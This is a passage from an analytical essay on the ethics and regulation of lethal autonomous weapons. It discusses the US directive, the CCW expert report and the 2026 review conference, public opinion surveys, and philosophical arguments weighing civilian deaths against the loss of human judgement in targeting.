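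The directive does not ban any category of target, but it exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review only if they attack objects. The Pentagon therefore also treats targeting people as more serious than targeting objects.

Under the American directive, a commander may approve a search and leave the choice of the particular target to the weapon, although people often take American policy to require a human to approve each strike. Andrew T. Walker, an ethicist at a Southern Baptist seminary, wrote in *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (National Review, 2026) that a human must be responsible for authorising deadly force and that this remained the military's stated policy. His account of the policy is correct only if launching a weapon counts as authorising whatever it later attacks.

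The directive doesn't say what the right level of judgement is, and American officials have defended this flexibility by arguing that the level should vary with the weapon and the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship from missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But the right level also depends on what human judgement is for. If its only purpose is to obey the law and hit the right targets, weapons will need less of it as they improve. If it also matters for its own sake, some minimum should remain however accurate weapons become. The only minimum the directive clearly implies is that somebody decides to use the weapon.

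### What the experts agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Their experts spent three years on a draft built around the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *Context-appropriate* means, roughly, that how much control people need depends on the target, the location and the weapon.

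The proposed requirement for human control weakened somewhat during the negotiations. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited weapons that operate without such control. By March 2026, ThePrint was describing human control as a measure to ensure that the weapons comply with existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that one delegation still wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow human control.

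In September 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) show why Israel and Britain preferred the new order. Israel objected that the old wording could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the limits they set, and the decision to activate it. Britain said that human mechanisms are only some of the controls an army needs, whereas the judgement has to remain human.

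Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It said that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond, and that constant control seems to contradict the idea of autonomy. The ICRC accepted that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but insisted that people must control its effects in a specific attack. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control would make human involvement remote or procedural. Panama argued that human control was needed to establish who is legally responsible for a war crime.

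These delegations mostly argued about whether a person can exercise enough control before an attack. The ICRC's answer is close to Wood's, although the ICRC wants much tighter limits on targets.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to In den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise both. It also requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Other parts deal with accountability and with reducing risks over a weapon's life.

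The report also describes which weapons it covers. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record before the report's adoption that a particular formation the attackers have identified differs from a category of targets within which the weapon makes its own selection. The report covers weapons that select within a category, including the munition in Tank-search. It apparently doesn't cover a missile that can only divide up a line of tanks its crew has already picked out. This is a good distinction, because in the missile's case somebody has judged those particular tanks.

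States deleted provisions to reach consensus. An earlier draft said states were not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch removed the passage. According to United Nations transcripts of the talks, he explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty and "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The measures for keeping control were also vague. The ICRC noted during the talks that they set no maximum area or search time, so a commander could not tell from them alone whether a two-day search is too long.

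The report links human judgement to legal compliance, so it doesn't address the view that a lawful killing can still wrong its victim. But Britain pointed out in the talks that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires judgements about expected harm and military advantage, so even a purely legal standard leaves some judgements to people.

### The 2026 review conference

States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Early on 21 November they gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028, Anews reports. The experts are to develop an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes the mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and says that Russia had refused the word "negotiate". Most states at the conference wanted a binding agreement,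 but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few governments can block what the rest want.

Most of the reasons that supporters of binding rules gave concern results and responsibility, though the campaign Stop Killer Robots also mentioned human dignity. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that without legal clarity, each country would adopt its own interpretation and so weaken the law. In a joint statement before the conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots warned of indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability (Human Rights Watch 2026). They also thought that armies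 would come to depend on the weapons if states waited to adopt rules.

Russia replied that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It said the weapons could reduce harm. It agreed that human control is important for obeying the law, but said each state should decide what form the control takes. Türkiye said the experts' report created no new legal standard, did not require constant direct control, and should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

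The case for relying on existing law is strongest where that law is clear, as in the ban on sending a weapon to attack civilians, and weak where states disagree about what the law requires. Türkiye, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it insisted in its own statement that even the passages of the report containing "must" bind each state only as far as its existing obligations do. The United States isn't a party either. Two armies could therefore both follow existing law as they understand it and still require quite different things of a commander before launch.

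A new treaty wouldn't automatically fix this, because if it only required "control and human judgement", states could go on disagreeing about what those words mean. The ICRC's limits on targets would be harder to reinterpret. But states can also leave treaties. ThePrint noted in March that several European countries had recently withdrawn from the ban on anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia.

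### An AI company and the churches

According to Walker, by March 2026 the Pentagon was taking steps to part ways with Anthropic because the company demanded that nobody use its model for fully automated strikes. A developer could make this demand because its model makes too many mistakes, in which case it should drop the demand once the model is good enough. It could also think that no machine should decide to kill, in which case it should keep the demand however good the model becomes. A government might accept either reason and still object to a private company limiting how the country's armed forces fight.

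The Holy See objects to lethal autonomous weapons for a reason that better sensors would not address. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and he called for a ban on these weapons. The Vatican's 2025 document on artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et nova*, connects the objection with the human capacity for moral judgement, which machines lack.

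Walker reaches a similar conclusion from Protestant premises. He argues that even an enemy is a morally responsible person, and that whoever kills him must bear responsibility for it. He also thinks soldiers should feel the weight of killing, because that helps keep them humane. Yet he would let AI identify legitimate targets as long as a human authorises the strike. As worded, his rule would permit Approval even if the officer knew nothing about the person to be killed. An officer who has only a label to go on can hardly recognise the target as a morally responsible person.

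### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analysing satellite pictures to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

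The autonomous system was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The middle is 4, although the paper also gives it as 3.5.) In the other eight countries, people on average leaned slightly towards finding it appropriate. The question described a defensive system, and they might have been less accepting of a weapon that searches for people to attack.

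Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected on principle were less willing to accept the autonomous system, but the relationship was fairly weak, at −0.17 on a standardised measure where zero means no relationship. Believing that AI benefits society predicted acceptance much better, at 0.74. The questions about benefits covered topics such as economic growth and helping political parties communicate with voters, which have no bearing on whether a machine may kill a soldier. The acceptance ratings are therefore poor evidence of considered moral judgement.

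Even if most people hold a view after careful thought, they could be wrong about what soldiers may do to each other. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more experience of these weapons or of the wars in which armies use them.

Public opinion can still matter in other ways. The laws of war appeal to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers, and a democracy has reason to care what its citizens will let soldiers do in their name. Opinion also matters to Sparrow's argument, which holds that killing by robot expresses contempt because people see it that way. The survey gives him only limited support. People like autonomous killing less than other military uses of AI, but most of these national averages don't suggest that they find it unacceptable.

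### The five cases under both standards

| Case | The Red Cross proposals | The American directive |
|---|---|---|
| Gunner | Not covered, because a person selects the target | Easily satisfied |
| Artillery | Not covered, for the same reason | Easily satisfied |
| Tank-search | An acceptable kind of target, but nobody can stop the munition | Permitted if officials approve the weapon and the commander sets suitable limits |
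| Person-search | Prohibited | No specific ban, so it depends on the law and on what counts as "appropriate" |
| Approval | Not covered, because an officer decides | No minimum time or information for the officer |

The two standards treat Tank-search similarly. Both allow a weapon to search for tanks within limits of time and area, but the ICRC's 2021 recommendations would probably also require a way to call the weapon off.

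The ICRC and the directive disagree in principle about weapons that search for people, but perhaps less in practice. An American commander who sent such a weapon into a town for two days would struggle to show that the attack was lawful. The disagreement is clearer if he uses a munition that can strike only once, in a trench that only enemy soldiers enter. The ICRC would forbid this because the target profile represents people. The directive could permit it, since the commander has judged that anyone in the trench is an enemy soldier, although one of them may be wounded or trying to surrender.

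The American standard probably gives the better answer about that one attack, if the commander would otherwise have shelled the trench. But once an army owns a weapon that seeks out people to attack, only its commanders' judgement keeps the weapon out of towns. The ICRC's rule doesn't depend on their judgement, and outsiders can check compliance more easily, because they can ask what a weapon is designed to recognise without finding out what a commander was thinking.

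The standards also differ on some objects. A weapon that targets lorries of a civilian make, because the enemy has requisitioned them, would break the ICRC's rule even on a road where every such lorry now carries troops. Under the directive, a commander could use it there if he had good evidence that the civilian lorries had gone.

Neither standard does much to limit Approval. A government could therefore give up Person-search, use the same software to list the same people, and have an officer spend a few seconds on each name.

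## Weighing fewer wrongful deaths against the loss of human judgement

Tight limits on autonomous weapons are easiest to defend when the weapons kill more civilians than human soldiers would. Suppose instead that over 1,000 attacks, soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 20. In both cases, the army would attack about 2,000 enemy combatants for the same military purpose. These figures are imaginary, but Arkin hopes for results of this kind, and Sparrow thinks they would not be enough.

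The army can save ten civilians if it no longer has a person judge each target shortly before the strike. Whether it should do so depends on how much that judgement is worth and what kind of reason we have to avoid losing it.

### Four ways to weigh the loss

Someone who judges only by outcomes will use the machine, because it would kill 20 civilians and soldiers would kill 30. She would still use it if it killed 29, and would go back to soldiers only if it killed more than 30. The casualty figures already reflect any mistakes that human judgement avoids.

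We could also treat the loss of judgement as a cost and add it to the deaths. Let *s* and *m* be the wrongful deaths that soldiers and machines would cause in *n* attacks. Let *c* be how bad it is, measured in wrongful deaths, to carry out one attack without human judgement. The machine is then the better choice when

*s* − *m* > *cn*.

Here the machine saves ten lives in 1,000 attacks, so the army should use it if *c* is below 0.01. Someone who would accept one extra civilian death to keep human judgement in 125 attacks, but not in fewer, sets *c* at 0.008. By that value, losing human judgement in all 1,000 attacks is as bad as eight deaths, fewer than the ten the machine prevents, so the army should use the machine.

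Nobody knows how to measure *c*, the moral loss when a machine replaces human judgement. Enemark has a similar doubt about proportionality, since a human life and a military objective have no common unit. But commanders have to make that comparison anyway, so the difficulty doesn't rule out weighing *c* against fewer wrongful deaths. The size of *c* also varies between attacks, depending on how much judgement the machine replaces.

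With a threshold, the army may give up human judgement for a large reduction in wrongful deaths but not for a small one. Suppose soldiers would wrongfully kill 30 people, and the machine must at least halve that number. The army may then use a machine that would kill 15, but if the machine would kill 16, the army must send soldiers and accept 14 more wrongful deaths.

That jump is awkward, though any threshold has one. A worse problem is how to state the threshold. If it is a proportion, a machine that cuts wrongful deaths from two to one can pass while a machine that cuts them from 300 to 200 fails, even though the second saves a hundred people. If it is a fixed number, say 50 lives, the army fails it in each of ten campaigns like ours but passes if it counts them as one campaign. Adding up the losses and gains avoids this, because both grow with the number of attacks.

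Finally, one could hold that the loss forbids using the machine whatever the gain.

| Civilians the machine would wrongly kill (soldiers: 30) | Only outcomes count | Loss counts as 8 deaths | Deaths must at least halve | Loss forbids use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Soldiers | Soldiers | Soldiers | Soldiers |
| 29 | Machine | Soldiers | Soldiers | Soldiers |
| 20 | Machine | Machine | Soldiers | Soldiers |
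| 15 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Soldiers |
| 0 | Machine | Machine | Machine | Soldiers |

An absolute ban on the machine doesn't commit the army to the terrible-looking outcome in the bottom right-hand cell, because the army can call off the attacks instead of sending soldiers. Then nobody kills the 30 civilians. The ban is hard to accept only when the attacks have to go ahead, for instance to stop an enemy from massacring a town.

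In that situation the usual defence of absolute prohibitions is weaker than it looks. A surgeon who refuses to kill a healthy patient for his organs lets five others die of disease, but when an army refuses the machine, its own soldiers kill the 30 civilians. Even if each of those deaths is an individual soldier's mistake or crime, sending soldiers while knowing roughly how many civilians they will kill is a policy, just as using the machine is. Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, rejects the ban's starting point, that a machine's targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it.

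It is not obvious which of these positions ordinary people hold. Someone who thinks the loss of human judgement rules out autonomous weapons, however many wrongful deaths they prevent, shouldn't become more favourable when the weapon makes fewer mistakes. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that support in American experiments has depended on the context, which suggests that many opponents are weighing the gain against the loss. It adds that these experiments often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated support.

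### Who gains and who bears the loss

The ten people the machine saves are civilians, who have a right not to be killed. The missing judgement concerns enemy combatants, who are liable to attack and, on Leveringhaus's own account, have no claim to mercy. An army that sends soldiers to keep mercy possible accepts ten civilian deaths so that some combatants might receive mercy they are not owed, which would be hard to explain to the civilians' families.

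However, using the machine can also mean that more combatants die. If soldiers would spare one lawful target in 200, the machine would kill ten combatants whom soldiers would have let live. Most people would still save the ten civilians. If soldiers would spare one in ten, the machine would kill 200 more combatants, and even someone who gives civilians strong priority might hesitate to use it. The true rate is unknown, and some spared combatants would go on to kill others.

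Perhaps combatants also have a claim about what may kill them, as Skerker and colleagues believe. But this claim is weaker than a civilian's claim not to be killed, because the combatant may permissibly be killed either way and objects only to the manner of his death. The 2,000 combatants far outnumber the ten civilians, but that matters only if the wrong to each combatant is serious enough to add up. Many people think that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. If being killed by a machine instead of a soldier is a minor wrong compared with being killed at all, 2,000 such wrongs may not outweigh even one civilian's life.

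Civilians might dread being killed by a robot so much that they would accept a greater risk of being killed by a human. Simpson and Müller compare this to shoppers who would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes a tax. They expect the dread to fade as robots become ordinary, much as people got used to self-checkout tills. Even if it doesn't fade, a civilian who feels it can't reasonably choose the greater risk for a neighbour who cares more about surviving.

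So the distribution favours the machine, which kills 20 people where soldiers would have killed 30. But the machine makes different mistakes, so some of those 20 would have survived if the army had sent soldiers.

Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, explain why this may be acceptable. They imagine three unconscious patients with a disease that will develop into one of three equally likely forms. Each form is harmless to a different patient and kills the other two. A drug reverses this, killing the patient who would have lived and curing the others. Once the doctors know which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means killing a particular healthy person to save two, which most people would refuse to do. But if the doctors have to program a medical robot before anyone knows the form, Francis and Karhu think it is permissible to program it to give the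 drug, because this cuts each patient's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third.

One objection is that we would judge it wrong to give the drug once we knew which form the disease took, whichever it was, so we should judge it wrong now. Francis and Karhu reply that this principle fits badly with ordinary morality. Most of us would prevent one death rather than any number of headaches, but we don't want to stop deliveries of aspirin, although the extra traffic is bound to kill somebody. They also imagine splitting the drug into three, each affecting only one patient. While nobody knows the form of the disease, a doctor should clearly give the first patient the drug that affects him, because it makes that patient safer and does nothing to the others. The same is true for the other two patients, and giving all three drugs has exactly the same effect as giving the single drug.

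This supports using the machine only if the machine makes everyone safer. Suppose 100,000 civilians live in the area, and soldiers would kill 30 of them more or less at random, so each civilian faces a 0.03% risk. The machine would kill only 20, but it mistakes long tools for rifles, so all its victims would be among the 2,000 people who carry such tools to work. Their risk would rise to 1%, a more than thirtyfold increase. Simpson and Müller adopt the philosopher James Lenman's principle that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected. This machine would fail that test. An army therefore has to find out whom its weapons kill by mistake, as well as how many.

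The attacker's own soldiers gain as well. The Blog of the APA cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's Principle of Unnecessary Risk, that an army permitted to fight should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary danger. Strawser uses it to defend remotely piloted drones as the latest of many weapons, starting with spears, that move soldiers further from harm. But a pilot in a distant control room is already safe, so the principle supports removing the pilot from the decision only where remote control doesn't work.

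When a target's status is in doubt, the benefits and losses are distributed differently. In Person-search, the man whom nobody considers may be a civilian, so the people who would benefit from greater accuracy also lose the protection of human judgement. The figure of 20 should already include everyone whom the machine mistook for a fighter, but someone has to find out who they were. If an extra 0.5% of the 2,000 people recorded as combatants were really civilians, the ten additional wrongful deaths would erase the machine's advantage. Such errors are fairly rare with tank crews, and investigators can often find them. But when the person killed is a man who sometimes carried messages for a militia, someone has to judge whether he was a combatant or a civilian before anyone can count his death as right or wrong.

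Some philosophers think people are liable to be killed only if they are responsible for an unjust threat. On this view, soldiers in uniform may not be liable either. If the 2,000 are resisting an unjust invasion, killing ten fewer civilians does little to justify the attacks.

### Who has to prove what

Leveringhaus says that defenders of autonomous weapons carry the burden of proof, and that the humanitarian gains must be large. By this standard, a small gain would not be enough, even if everyone were sure of it.

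It is reasonable to demand evidence from the army, because it wants to expose other people to a new danger and it has the weapon and the records, much as a drug company has the drug and the trial results. Ten fewer deaths in 1,000 attacks would be weak evidence. If soldiers and machines were equally dangerous and killed 50 civilians between them, a gap of ten or more would arise by chance about one time in five, and more often if single strikes tended to kill several people. A fall from 300 deaths to 200 in 10,000 attacks would be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the army would have used the weapon 10,000 times before learning whether it should. It could avoid some of that use by letting the software pick targets while people still made the decisions, and then comparing their choices.

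The comparison also needs the right benchmark. Enemark objects that advocates compare machines with soldiers' past failings when they should consider how much people could improve. If soldiers' conduct got worse, he points out, worse machines would become acceptable by the same reasoning. In our example, if better training would cut the wrongful deaths soldiers cause from 30 to 18, a machine that causes 20 would be no improvement.

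Defenders reply that refusing a safer weapon needs justifying too. Simpson and Müller ask why civilians would not reasonably agree to something that lowers their risk. Some object that the risk is shared unequally. Simpson and Müller reply that if we refused to protect anyone unless we could protect everyone equally, we would have to condemn Oskar Schindler, the German businessman who rescued some Jews from the Nazis but could not rescue them all.

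In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) sees a double standard in how people judge autonomous weapons and driverless cars. People look forward to driverless cars because human error causes over 90% of road accidents, and they accept that the cars will sometimes kill. He argues that almost every objection to autonomous weapons also applies to the cars. He also expects the weapons to endanger few civilians because armies would use them only in militarised zones, but nothing about the technology guarantees that armies will limit them to those zones.

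Dombrovszki's comparison with driverless cars supports his argument less than he wants. We don't let a company sell a driverless car just because it might turn out to be safe, so the same standard would require evidence about weapons too. Someone can also worry about machines choosing whom to kill and still consistently take a driverless taxi, because a weapon is meant to kill, while a car kills only when something goes wrong. But Dombrovszki is right that once we have evidence that a machine is safer, we don't normally demand that it be *much* safer.

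Leveringhaus therefore owes the ten civilians an explanation of why saving them isn't enough. His stated answer, that somebody might have shown mercy to a combatant, is weak. A better answer is that the casualty figures omit other possible harms. He discusses the fear that autonomous weapons will lead to more wars, but he thinks this is hard to establish and objectionable only if the extra wars are unjust. He worries more about secret, small-scale attacks. A stealthy weapon that needs no radio contact could enter another country and destroy a research facility, and the public would have little chance to find out or object.

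If the reduction in wrongful deaths has to be large because the evidence is uncertain and outsiders have few ways to check what armies are doing, the required reduction should shrink as the evidence and the checks improve. If it has to be large because mercy is precious, it should stay the same however much we learn. The first reason is easier to defend to a civilian.

### What shifts the balance

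The choice probably depends most on whether an equally accurate weapon is available under human control. If a pilot could use the same munition and also wrongly kill 20 civilians, the ten lives are saved by better sensors and guidance, not by removing the human. Someone who counts only outcomes would then have no preference, and everyone else would choose the pilot.

The case is harder if the pilot is slightly less accurate than the machine. If the loss of judgement is as bad as eight deaths, the army should prefer the pilot even if he would kill 27 civilians, seven more than the machine. Anyone who finds that shocking should give the loss of judgement less weight. Where jamming makes piloting impossible, the alternative to the machine is again to send soldiers, or not to attack.

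Enemark thinks targeting objects is less serious than targeting people, and calls weapons aimed at objects "non-lethal" because their designers don't intend them to kill anyone. That is fair for a gun that shoots down missiles, since there is nobody in a missile to respect or spare. The main danger is to people nearby, and he mentions a munition that misses a missile and hits an airliner. But whoever attacks a tank expects its crew to die, so Tank-search belongs between missile defence and Person-search. Simpson and Müller think machines could also identify pick-up trucks with heavy machine guns mounted on the back, in areas where an armed group is known to operate.

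Whether force is defensive matters less to the case for removing human judgement than people tend to assume. A country fighting a purely defensive war may bomb a distant factory, and it usually has plenty of time for someone to consider the strike. When a missile is approaching a ship, by contrast, people will die within seconds if nothing fires, and the missile can be identified by its approach. A person with four seconds to decide would add hardly any judgement, so little is lost by leaving that person out.

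Enemark also thinks the human involvement required depends on where the weapon is used. He distinguishes a "green-light" arrangement, in which the weapon attacks only if a person approves, from a "red-light" one, in which it attacks unless a person stops it. He thinks the red-light arrangement may be enough in places with few civilians, such as much of the sea and air, provided the weapon stays there or someone can withdraw it quickly. In some places he would allow neither arrangement. He would be stricter still with the police, because their job is to protect everyone's life, including the suspect's.

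The longer a weapon runs, the more the facts can change, and the war itself may end. Leveringhaus compares autonomous weapons to landmines and asks how anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine on the high seas after a ceasefire. Unlike an old mine, the submarine might still be in excellent working order. Once the war ends, the sailors it is designed to attack are no longer liable to attack, so every target it selects would be a mistake, even if it had made none during the war.

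### If every small step is harmless

If a weapon strikes one second after a person has judged the target, nobody would object if it took two seconds instead, and nobody who accepts two would object to three. If we repeat this step about 172,800 times, we have a weapon that searches for two days, yet no single added second seems to have made it unacceptable. It looks as if we must either accept Person-search or believe that one extra second can make an acceptable weapon unacceptable.

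Part of the puzzle goes away once we see that each step adds a small risk and that these risks add up. The commander who searched 100 square kilometres of farmland and woodland could expect to come across 0.64 civilian machines an hour. Each extra second adds less than 0.0002 to the expected total, which nobody would notice, but over two days the total reaches about 31.

The vagueness that remains is ordinary. A child doesn't become an adult on any particular day, but we can still tell a six-year-old from a forty-year-old. Similarly, we can know that Gunner involves enough human judgement and that Person-search doesn't, without knowing exactly how much is enough.

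Armies reduce human involvement task by task. Software first steers the drone, then tracks the target, then suggests what to track. Enemark warns that this can take human control below an acceptable level even though people still do some tasks and nobody calls the weapon fully autonomous. He also distrusts designs that let an operator hand over control by flicking a switch, because they make it easy to give in to temptation. Officials will probably approve every change if they compare it only with the previous version, so they need to compare it with what people did at the beginning.

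Legislators can set a precise limit, such as a ban on targeting people or a maximum search time of one hour. The exact cutoff is arbitrary, as it is with speed limits, because a 61-minute search is not meaningfully worse than a 59-minute one. But outsiders can check whether an army obeys a precise limit, and the army can't loosen it gradually without anyone noticing. However, such a limit forbids some acceptable attacks and allows some bad ones.

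A sliding scale requires more human involvement as the danger rises. This fits the moral facts better, and it is roughly what diplomats mean by "context-appropriate" control. But a high score on one factor can hide a complete failure on another. Suppose officials score a planned attack from 0 to 10 for the weapon's accuracy, the commander's knowledge of the area and the ability to call the weapon off, and allow it if the average is at least 6. A two-day search of a town with excellent software and a reliable recall signal could score 10, 0 and 10, and so be allowed even though the commander knew nothing about the people there.

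Setting a separate minimum for each respect prevents this. If the attack must score at least 5 in every respect, the search of the town fails, however good the software is. Whether a borderline case meets a minimum may still be unclear, but a strength in one respect can no longer make up for a weakness in another.

A strict minimum is still a small absolute ban, though, so it too faces the objection that breaking it could save many lives. The objection is serious when the minimum requires that a weapon can be called off. A commander may know that only missiles will enter the area, and insisting on a recall signal could then get a ship's crew killed. It seems better to let good knowledge of what will enter the area make up for a missing recall signal, as a sliding scale does.

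The objection is much weaker against requiring a minimum of knowledge. Suppose someone says that the commander should have the machine search the town without knowing who is there, because it would wrongly kill only 20 people where soldiers would kill 30. Those figures came from attacks in other places. If he doesn't know who is in this town, he has little reason to think they apply there, so by ignoring the minimum he also loses his evidence that the machine would save anyone.
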